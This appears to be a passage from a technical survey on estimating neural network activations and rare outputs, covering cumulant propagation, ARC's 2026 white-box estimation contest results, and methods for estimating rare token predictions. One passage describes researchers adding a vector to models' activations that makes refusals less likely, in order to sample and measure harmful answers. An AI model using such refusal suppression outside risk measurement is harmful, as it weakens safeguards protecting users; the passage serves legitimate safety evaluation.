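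### Hermite expansions and power cumulants

The slope rule is the first term of a longer formula. A Hermite expansion writes an activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to a particular normal distribution. Stopping after any term gives the best approximation by a polynomial of that degree, in mean squared error. For a standard normal z,

max(0, z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) + …

The algorithm makes a separate expansion for each neuron, using that neuron's own mean and variance. Combining two expansions gives the covariance of the activations. For standard normal inputs with correlation r, it is

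0.25·r + 0.08·r² + …

The first term is the slope rule. In a wide network r is small, so the algorithm can drop the later terms. When third-order and higher cumulants are present, a more general formula sums over every way of linking the neurons' expansions through the cumulants. The algorithm again keeps only the largest terms.

However, a variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so r = 1. The first term alone gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

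Wu and colleagues solve it with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons' activations. They expand the square or cube of the activation function, so a repeated neuron appears only once, as a power. In the example, the mean of a² is exactly ½, and subtracting 0.399² gives the correct variance of 0.341.

Removing the power cumulants and the extra number for odd K stopped the error from falling with width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. Formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU with normal input go back at least to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999, and ARC introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022. The new work extends these ideas to any order and identifies which terms a wide network needs.

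### The factorised form

The third-order cumulants of n neurons form an n × n × n array, which has about 17 million entries at width 256. Passing it through a layer's weights takes on the order of n⁴ operations, or nᴷ⁺¹ for cumulants of order K.

The third-order array has a shorter description because the algorithm builds it from three matrices with n rows. Each entry is a sum of products of three numbers, one from each matrix. Multiplying these matrices by the weights takes on the order of n³ operations, and the algorithm can do this without writing out the full array. Whenever K is at least 3, this factorised form reduces the number of operations from order nᴷ⁺¹ to order nᴷ and gives exactly the same estimate.

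For K = 3, the tables gain 6n columns at every layer, so the total operation count grows with the square of the depth. At width 256, the factorised form stops saving computation at about 27 hidden layers, judging by the leading terms of the researchers' operation counts.

For K = 1 and K = 2 there is nothing to factorise. In a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, K = 1 takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and K = 2 takes about as much as 700 runs.

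### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent normal weights with variance 2/n. The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order e² in O(n²/e²) operations, the same order as sampling. If e² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised algorithm needs only O(n/e²) operations, a factor of n fewer. Both theorems require that e shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so that K stays bounded.

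The saving can be more than a factor of n, depending on the target error. For a squared error of exactly 1/n³, sampling takes n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ operations. The basic algorithm with K = 3 takes n⁴ operations, and the factorised one takes n³. A slightly stricter target requires K = 4, which multiplies the algorithm's operations by n. The basic version then saves nothing over sampling, and the factorised version saves a factor of n.

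If the required accuracy stays the same while the network becomes wider, the algorithm needs fewer cumulants. Once 1/n is well below e², even K = 1 is accurate enough, and it takes only about as much computation as two runs. The differential equation for an epidemic has the same advantage in a large population. The theorems don't cover the case where the width stays fixed and the accuracy target becomes stricter, and nobody knows whether an algorithm of this kind can match sampling in that case.

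### Results at width 256

The theorems leave out constants, so they do not show that the algorithm beats sampling at any particular width. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, for K from 1 to 4. They compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion runs and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

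At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much computation to match the factorised versions. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was roughly 10 to 100, and the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Quasi-Monte Carlo with Sobol points improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. All 256 inputs to a random network have similar importance, so the network lacks the low effective dimension that helped quasi-Monte Carlo on the mortgage problem.

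In networks with 4 hidden layers, the error fell as 1/nᴷ at large widths, as the theory predicts. At small widths, a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse, because terms that are negligible in a wide network are still large in a narrow one. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

### Rare outputs

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold. A neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and 4 hidden layers, including the threshold layer. With K = 3, the factorised algorithm took about as much computation as N = 5,695 runs.

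For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. By the formula for rare events, sampling would need about 6 million runs to be that accurate, over 1,000 times the N = 5,695 runs that the same computation allows. With 5,695 runs, about 99 tests in 100 would record no event, and the other would give an estimate 100 times too high. For probabilities below 1/N, plain sampling therefore has a larger mean squared error than always answering zero.

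The researchers also tried extrapolating from samples. In one version, they estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from sampled runs and assumed that the input was normally distributed. This did better than answering zero, but worse than cumulant propagation. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights instead made little difference, so most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants.

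Small departures from a normal distribution matter much more for a rare event than for an average. If the threshold's input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2/3, a normal variable would exceed 3 about 3.4 times in a million, but a slight lopsidedness (a skewness of 0.1) would more than double that rate. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples improved the extrapolation, but calculating it from the weights improved it more. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At lower probabilities, no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

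### Training and running time

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can also guide training. Ordinary training estimates a network's average error from a few sampled inputs and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Wu and colleagues instead used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. They joined the two into one network that received the same input twice, and calculated the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

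The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on 36 sampled inputs per step, which took about the same amount of computation. One possible reason is that the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights less random. Also, sampling errors are independent from one step to the next and partly cancel out, whereas the algorithm's error is systematic and can push the weights in the same wrong direction repeatedly.

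The algorithms' advantage over sampling is not yet as large in running time as it is in FLOPs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often do worse than sampling on running time, though Wu and colleagues still measured an advantage with 2 hidden layers. Their code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently. It also calculates many entries of symmetric arrays more than once, and the FLOP counts leave out this repeated work. The researchers expect better code to close much of the gap, especially for wide networks, but have not shown this.

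### Activation functions, inputs and weights

The theorems cover polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments use ReLUs. The formula for passing cumulants through an activation function has finitely many terms for a polynomial but infinitely many for a ReLU, and at a fixed width the infinite sum may not converge. Wu and colleagues expect that stopping after a fixed number of terms still gives an error that shrinks with width at the same rate. Their experiments support this, but they have not proved it.

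The algorithm also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that such descriptions could exist for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. If the inputs are known only through examples, such as photographs or text, the algorithm has no exact distribution to start from. Extending it to that case is an open problem.

Random weights are the most restrictive condition. If all 256 neurons in a layer were copies of one another, a weighted sum of their activations would be no closer to a normal distribution than a single activation. Training does not usually make neurons that similar, but ARC says that particular higher-order departures from a normal distribution can become much more important in trained networks. An algorithm that drops cumulants because they are small in random networks could therefore drop ones that matter in a trained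 network.

Cumulant propagation returns a single figure for each output, with no error bar, so the estimate alone would not reveal the problem. The researchers know how accurate their estimates are because they also ran each network 17 billion times.

### The effect of depth

Even in random networks, each additional layer adds error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times

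(L/n)ᴷ,

where the constant depends only on K. Doubling both the depth and the width would then leave this limit unchanged, while doubling only the depth would multiply it by 2ᴷ. In tests at width 256, the error did grow roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks. Sampling needs no more runs in a deeper network.

The conjecture gives a rough depth at which the two methods have equal errors. For K of 3 or more, the factorised algorithm takes on the order of L²·nᴷ operations, as many as about L·nᴷ⁻² runs of the network. With constants set to one, the errors are equal when L is n^(2/(K+1)). At width 256 that is 16 hidden layers for K = 3 and about 9 for K = 4, which is consistent with sampling being more accurate at 8 layers. Quadrupling the width to 1,024 only raises these depths to 32 and 16.

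The advantage of analysis over sampling therefore grows with width and shrinks with depth, and width has to grow much faster than depth to preserve it. Wu and colleagues believe an algorithm exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found one. In June 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on their methods, which it said "break down as the depth grows".

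## A 2026 contest between analysis and sampling

ARC ran its contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, and accepted any method, whether it sampled the network, analysed the weights or did both. ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. Both prize phases set the same task, but Phase 1 used narrow, deep networks and Phase 2 used wide, shallow ones. Comparing the phases gives a rough test of how a network's shape affects the choice of method.

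### The task and the score

According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, an entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron over standard normal inputs. The organisers score only the estimates for the last layer, which they compare with averages over about a billion runs of the network.

Software counts the floating-point operations that an entry uses on each network. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. One run of a network with L layers of n neurons takes about 2n²L operations, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The shapes and budgets in the table come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (both 2026).

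| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations per run | 1.0 million | 4.2 million | 33.6 million |
| Budget per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Runs the budget allows | 65,000 | 65,000 | 66,000 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

The budget grew with the network, so a sampler could always afford about 65,000 runs.

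An entry's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a floor, which AIcrowd's page listed as 0.5 in June and participants in both phases report as 0.1. With a floor of 0.1, an analytic method that uses 1% of the budget scores no better than an equally accurate one that uses 10%. With plain sampling, halving the number of runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier, so the score is the same anywhere between 10% and 100% of the budget. In Phase 1, the grader's Monte Carlo estimate scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

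### Phase 1: sampling wins on deep networks

AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Several participants tried to avoid sampling. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, used 499,000 random networks to train a program that passes means, covariances and a compressed summary of the third-order cumulants from layer to layer. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a version of cumulant propagation with constants fitted to keep it accurate in deep networks. Team Puffi, in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, kept ARC's third-order method but replaced its treatment of fourth-order cumulants with an approximation that takes less computation.

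The table compares these entries with two that run the network on a fixed set of points. One is described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), and the other is by Team Puffi. Some of the figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the published methods. Errors and scores are in units of 10⁻⁷, and participants reported all of them except the Monte Carlo reference.

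| Phase 1 entry | Error | Budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo reference | 6.47 | 100% | 6.47 |
| Pepper, no sampling | 150 | 13% | 19.5 |
| *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, no sampling | 58.9 | 30% | 17.7 |
| Team Puffi, no sampling | 26.6 | 62% | 16.5 |
| skye_nygaard, fixed points | 2.42 | 64% | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, fixed points with an analytic correction | 1.89 | 48% | 0.91 |

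The sampling-free entries scored 2.5 to 3 times worse than plain Monte Carlo, and those that used fixed points scored 4 to 7 times better. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a similar result from a team that tried both approaches. The team's sampler, which used pairs of opposite inputs, scored 23 times better than its analytic method.

Pepper attributes the poor results to replacing the full array of third-order cumulants with an n × n table. Carrying the full array through 32 layers would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget, but the table explained only about half of the variation in the cumulants it represented in the deeper layers, compared with 93% for the full array. According to jamesrahenry, Team Puffi found that going to fourth order would take about a hundred times the budget and still be less accurate than the team's own approximation.

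Small changes in how arithmetic was counted could change a score substantially. The score of *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* rose from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 17.7 × 10⁻⁷ when the organisers began to count 64-bit arithmetic double, although its estimates stayed the same. Its score was already worse than plain sampling's before the change.

The published entries are also a selected sample. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first part of jamesrahenry's survey, mentions a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without a description. In the final rescoring of the public entries, the organisers removed two with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which no published method could explain. Separately, marius_binner had pointed out in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation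 on every private test network but different amounts on the public ones. After the removals, the leading score was 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling, and the method behind it was still unpublished in August.

### A fixed set of 66,048 points

The contest's networks add no constants to their weighted sums, so doubling an input doubles every activation. An activation's average over normally distributed inputs is therefore its average over inputs of length one, multiplied by the mean input length, which is about 16 in 256 dimensions. This turns the task into integration over a sphere, and skye_nygaard used a set of directions that gives the exact average of every polynomial up to degree five.

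The corners of a regular hexagon have this property in two dimensions. The average of cos²θ over the six corners is exactly ½, as it is over the whole circle. The hexagon first fails at degree six, because cos 6θ equals 1 at every corner but averages zero over the circle.

In 256 dimensions, skye_nygaard combined 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and added the opposite of each direction, which makes 66,048 points. Lines from different groups always cross at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so the points are spread very evenly. Pairing each point with its opposite cancels any part of the output that changes sign when the input does.

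This reduced the error to 2.42 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.7 times lower than the Monte Carlo reference with about the same number of runs. With ordinary arithmetic, the runs would have taken 99% of the budget. skye_nygaard cut this to 64% with a version of Strassen's algorithm, which splits matrices into blocks and multiplies them with seven block products instead of eight. Applying it five times takes 16,807 (7⁵) products instead of 32,768 (8⁵), although it also needs more additions. The score was 4.2 times better than the reference, but a factor of about 1.5 came from this faster arithmetic, which a plain sampler could have used too.

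Other leading entries also skipped neurons that had no effect. jamesrahenry describes an entry by ely2sh that first ran 1,024 points and dropped neurons that stayed inactive on all of them. This cut computation by about 8% with almost no loss of accuracy. But keeping only neurons that activated at least 16 times doubled the error, because rarely active neurons can have a large effect on later layers.

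A better fixed set of points would hardly have helped. jamesrahenry reports a computer-checked bound by another participant, kaileh57, for 32-layer networks in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, no fixed set of this size with nonnegative weights can reduce the expected error by more than about 0.023%. Further progress therefore has to come from negative weights or from information about the particular network.

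These entries are partly analysis. They use the fact that the network has no added constants and calculate the first layer exactly, and some also drop neurons or choose corrections to suit the network. But their estimates depend on the assumption that the chosen points are representative of all inputs, so they are not mechanistic in ARC's sense. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which often beat random sampling without being mechanistic. A good score in the contest therefore doesn't show that a method has deduced its answer from the weights.

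### Where the crossover lies

To separate the effects of width and depth, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain Monte Carlo on networks of five widths and seven depths. Each method had computation equivalent to 2n runs. The table gives the approximate depth beyond which sampling was more accurate.

| Width | Crossover depth |
|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 |
| 128 | 24 |
| 256 | 32 |
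| 512 | 32–48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

The error law (L/n)ᴷ that Wu and colleagues conjectured gives a similar pattern. Covariance propagation, which has K = 2, takes as much computation as n runs, up to a constant factor. Setting (L/n)² equal to 1/n gives a crossover depth proportional to √n, so it should rise fourfold between widths 64 and 1,024. The measured depths are consistent with a fourfold rise but too coarse to confirm it.

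The Phase 1 networks, with width 256 and depth 32, were at this crossover. The median ratio of the two methods' errors was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). However, that comparison gave sampling only 512 runs, and the contest allowed about 127 times as many. The extra runs reduce sampling's error in proportion, but an analytic method has to track more cumulants to improve, which took too much computation and gained too little accuracy at that depth.

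### Phase 2: analysis wins on wide networks

AIcrowd says it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's question on the contest forum. Searches in early December found no announced winners for either phase.

Phase 2 offers $100,000 in prizes, double the Phase 1 total, including $50,000 for the best score and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling. The score prizes depend on a re-run with new networks, so the public leaderboard is not final.

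*Everything we tried* gives the most detailed account of a Phase 2 method. It is by 504aldo, a one-person team that was about tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The table shows how the method improved, in the same units of 10⁻⁷. The errors and scores are leaderboard results as 504aldo reported them, except for the sampling row, which is an approximate figure from the same post.

| Phase 2 method | Error | Budget used | Score |
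|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| AIcrowd's example program for covariance propagation | 39.3 | 2% | 3.93 |
| Third-order cumulants | 0.446 | 50% | 0.222 |
| The same, with approximate fourth-order cumulants | 0.226 | 49% | 0.111 |
| The same, with less computation | 0.213 | 25% | 0.054 |
| Leading entries on 10 September | 0.17–0.20 | 15–16% | about 0.03 |

The final version has an error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸, about 56 times lower than that of plain sampling with the full budget, and uses a quarter of the computation. This makes its score about 220 times better, which 504aldo rounds to 200. If the best fixed-point designs had kept their sevenfold Phase 1 advantage over plain sampling, cumulant propagation would still have scored about 30 times better than those designs.

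### The error law and the two phases

Between the phases, the ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. Under the error law, the error of a third-order method, relative to the variance of a single run, should therefore fall by a factor of 8³, or 512, and that of covariance propagation by 8², or 64.

Single runs varied more in Phase 2, so 65,000 runs gave a less accurate average. The sampling errors imply a variance of about 0.08, compared with 0.04 in Phase 1. Any fall in an analytic method's error is therefore about twice as large when measured relative to this variance.

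According to jamesrahenry, Team Puffi's approximation had an error 77% lower than the plain third-order method's on the same Phase 1 networks. The plain method's error was therefore about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. 504aldo's first third-order version had an error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2, which is about 270 times lower, or about 500 times lower relative to the variance. The factor of 500 is this close to 512 partly by luck, because these are rough figures for two teams' versions of the method.

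Covariance propagation improved less than the law predicts. Pepper measured an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a version of it in Phase 1, and AIcrowd's example program had an error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ in Phase 2. The error fell by a factor of 15, or nearly 30 relative to the variance, compared with a predicted factor of 64. This doesn't contradict the law, which is a conjectured upper limit, but it shows that the law is only a rough guide to the size of an improvement.

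Team Puffi also found that, at width 256, the error grew as depth to the power 2.7 for third-order cumulants and 4.1 for fourth-order cumulants, close to the law's exponents of 3 and 4.

The phases differed in more than the shape of the networks. In Phase 1, entries could do calculations outside the operation counter, though the time these took counted against them. Phase 2 banned this, which made some samplers that relied on specially compiled code ineligible. Participants in Phase 2 also had more time, and could read and reuse what others had published after Phase 1.

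The results for covariance propagation depend much less on these changes, because both versions are simple, standard methods. In Phase 1 it used about 0.8% of the budget, enough for 520 runs, which would have given an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly higher than its own. In Phase 2 it used enough computation for about 1,500 runs, and its error was one-thirteenth of what those runs would have given. Much of this gain must come from the networks' shape.

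The larger budget doesn't explain the reversal either. ARC's standard third-order algorithm takes about 30n³L² operations, the same as 15nL runs of the network. That is about 123,000 runs for the Phase 1 networks and 246,000 for those in Phase 2. The computation it needed therefore rose relative to sampling, from almost twice the budget in Phase 1 to nearly four times the budget in Phase 2.

### What the third-order method spends its computation on

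The ReLUs in each layer create a new set of third-order cumulants, which the method has to carry through all later layers. By the last of 16 layers there are 15 of these sets, each described by its own large matrices. Handling them takes 95% of the computation in 504aldo's final version, while the covariances take less than 3%.

The older sets can be compressed but not discarded. When 504aldo kept only the four most recent sets, the error rose about 50-fold to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, hardly better than sampling with the full budget. After four layers, a set that began with 1,024 dimensions can be compressed to 384 with little loss of accuracy, and after seven layers to 224. Compressing them much further sharply increases the error.

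An exact rearrangement of the algebra had already cut the computation from 83% of the budget to 50%. Compressing the older sets cut it to 37%, and fast matrix multiplication to 25%. The organisers confirmed in September that the rules allowed fast multiplication of this kind.

Calculating the fourth-order cumulants in full would have taken at least another 95% of the budget. 504aldo found that the part needed was nearly proportional to the covariances, with a different constant for each layer. Using this pattern halved the error with almost no extra computation. The constants come from eight sample networks. Nobody has explained why the pattern holds, so it would need checking again for networks that aren't random or have a different shape.

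The leading entries were slightly more accurate and used about 15% of the budget, but on 10 September 504aldo did not know how they worked. The operation count also excludes the work of finding such methods. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, and the post lists 25 failed ideas.

### Combining sampling and analysis

Many Phase 1 entries combined sampling with analysis. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes one that sampled the first 31 layers and treated the last one analytically. Others used an analytic estimate as a control variate. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* applied this inside the network and reached a score of 2.90 × 10⁻⁷, about twice as good as plain sampling. Team Puffi combined its fixed points with an analytic estimate for the ninth layer. The team measured a 17.6% reduction in final error (95% confidence interval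 7.8% to 26.3%).

Combining two improvements can gain little if both remove the same errors. According to jamesrahenry, the participant qi_zhang5 found that a simple control variate reduced the error 1.42-fold with random points, but only 1.04-fold with Sobol points, which are evenly spread. The Sobol points had already removed most of the variation that the control variate could predict.

A simple weighted average worked well in Phase 2 when neither method was very accurate. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from an improved form of sampling. The sampled estimate had 2.65 times the mean squared error of the analytic one, but their errors were almost uncorrelated. If they were exactly uncorrelated, the error of the average would be

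0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2.65 = 0.73

times that of covariance propagation alone. The measured figure was 0.75, a reduction of 25%. The sampling raised the entry's use of the budget from 2.4% to 9.3%, which did not affect the score because both figures are below the 10% floor.

The same approach gains almost nothing with an accurate third-order method. If one estimate has 56 times the mean squared error of the other and their errors are independent, the best weighted average reduces the better estimate's mean squared error by only 1.8%. Getting even that from 504aldo's method and plain sampling would require using the entire budget again on samples. 504aldo calculated that control variates would be worthwhile only if they reduced the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300, and the best available reduced it by a factor of 1.5.

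## Trained networks and rare outputs

The contest's networks had random weights, so nothing made their neurons depend on each other in any particular way. Training adjusts the weights together to perform a task, which can create dependences between neurons that random networks almost never have.

Suppose two neurons hold a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. With two ReLUs, a network can compute c = |a + b| − 1, which is 1 if a and b are equal and −1 if they differ. Each pair of these three values is independent, so the covariances between them are zero, yet any two values determine the third. The sum a + b + c is 3 on a quarter of inputs and −1 on the rest, so a neuron that computes max(0, a + b + c − 2) has an average output of 0.25. If a, b and c were instead jointly normal with the same means, variances and covariances, the average would be 0.107.

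The error is larger for rare outputs. If an output requires ten separate groups like this to reach 3 at once, its probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Someone who assumed that uncorrelated neurons were independent would calculate (1/8)¹⁰, or about one in a billion.

Third-order cumulants would reveal this dependence, because the average of a·b·c is 1. In a random network of width 256, such cumulants are typically no larger than about 0.004. But a dependence can involve any number of neurons. If twenty neurons hold values of +1 or −1 whose product is always 1, any nineteen of them can be independent. Only a cumulant of order 20 would then reveal the dependence, and tracking cumulants of that order at width 256 would take cumulant propagation on the order of 256²⁰ operations, or about 10⁴⁸.

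Whenever its estimates for random networks are badly wrong for a trained one, ARC expects that some structure explains the error, and that an algorithm given a description of that structure could correct the estimate. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the organisation does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

### Four ways to estimate a rare prediction

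Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often a model would predict one particular token (a word, part of a word or symbol) on random inputs. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. For any input, each model gives a score, called a logit, to each of 48,262 tokens and predicts the token with the highest score. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently from a known distribution, such as English words or hexadecimal characters.

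For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (4.3 billion) random strings and chose up to 256 tokens that the models predicted between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings. The methods under test could use only about 65,536 runs per token, in which a one-in-a-million prediction would usually not occur. The reference probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion prediction occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 50%.

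Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. The other takes a random walk through the possible strings, changing one token at a time and favouring strings that give the target a high logit. It can find combinations of tokens that the first method misses, for example when the model predicts the target only if the last two tokens match.

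The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random strings and extrapolate from its logits or its last activations. The simpler one records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each string and fits a normal distribution to these gaps. Hilton said in *Low probability estimation* (2025) that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits did not capture the tails well.

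Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits the last activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial examples, and calculates the share that would produce the target. Sorting the parts lets it calculate this share without checking every example. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, as the alarm calculation did for its conditions. If they are, and both matter equally, detecting a probability of one in a billion takes about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. If one part matters twice as much as the other, it takes about 100,000 runs, and if only one part matters, it still takes a billion.

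### Importance sampling comes first

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by its Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q, so an error by a given factor counts the same for common and rare tokens. Underestimates add more to the loss than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of input. The last column shows the factor by which estimates were typically wrong, calculated from the squared errors in log-probability that Wu and Hilton also report.

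| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

The constant guess serves as the baseline in place of plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. All four methods beat this baseline, though the normal distribution barely did. Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation at every model size. Of the two forms of importance sampling, changing positions separately worked better on the one-layer model, and the random walk worked better on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations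 of tokens.

This is evidence against the claim that analysis should do better than testing on trained networks, at least with current methods. But it is a weak test, because neither extrapolation method deduces anything from the weights of the earlier layers. Both sample the model first and then assume something about the distribution of the results. Importance sampling, by contrast, uses gradients, which depend on all the weights, and Hilton concedes that the division between white-box and black-box methods is somewhat arbitrary here. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, so most of its remaining error came from treating uncorrelated parts as independent.

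Importance sampling also fails when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find, however many runs are made. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but someone who recognised the function could treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

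### A different measure, a different winner

An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester would not normally know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned exactly zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

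Parulekar and Liu added a method that applies splitting to the activations just before the output. It fits a distribution to these activations and draws points from it. It then discards the points furthest from producing the target, replaces them with copies of the rest, and moves the copies at random. It repeats these steps until the points produce the target.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD and both forms of importance sampling on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than the new method under the Itakura–Saito loss, because that loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. QLD's false alarms might be acceptable to someone looking for catastrophic failures, but they would waste the time of someone deciding which of many small risks to investigate.

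The new method still relies partly on a guess about the shape of a distribution. As Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, by default it treats the activations as independent once it has removed their correlations. Its success also depends on allowing for extreme values. In matched tuning runs, the median loss was about five times higher with normal distributions than with heavier-tailed ones.

### Whole answers from larger models

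Harmful answers are harder to block than a single unwanted token, because they are harder to define and can take many forms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with randomly sampled tokens, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

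To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from this version and used importance sampling to correct for the change. Their estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Estimating a probability of about one in 10,000 took only 500 answers. With that many answers, plain sampling would have had a 5% chance of finding any harmful ones.

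Very small estimates are hard to check, since 10,000 ordinary answers cannot confirm a probability of one in ten million. Estimates can also change greatly with the wording of a question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also study whole texts, using an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Their program repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version, favouring rare properties such as being very hard to read. It then corrects for this bias, as importance sampling does.

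### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The analytic approach has had its clearest successes on much smaller trained networks. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of ReLU neurons after each. ARC aims to deduce from the weights how often a network gives the right answer when the numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

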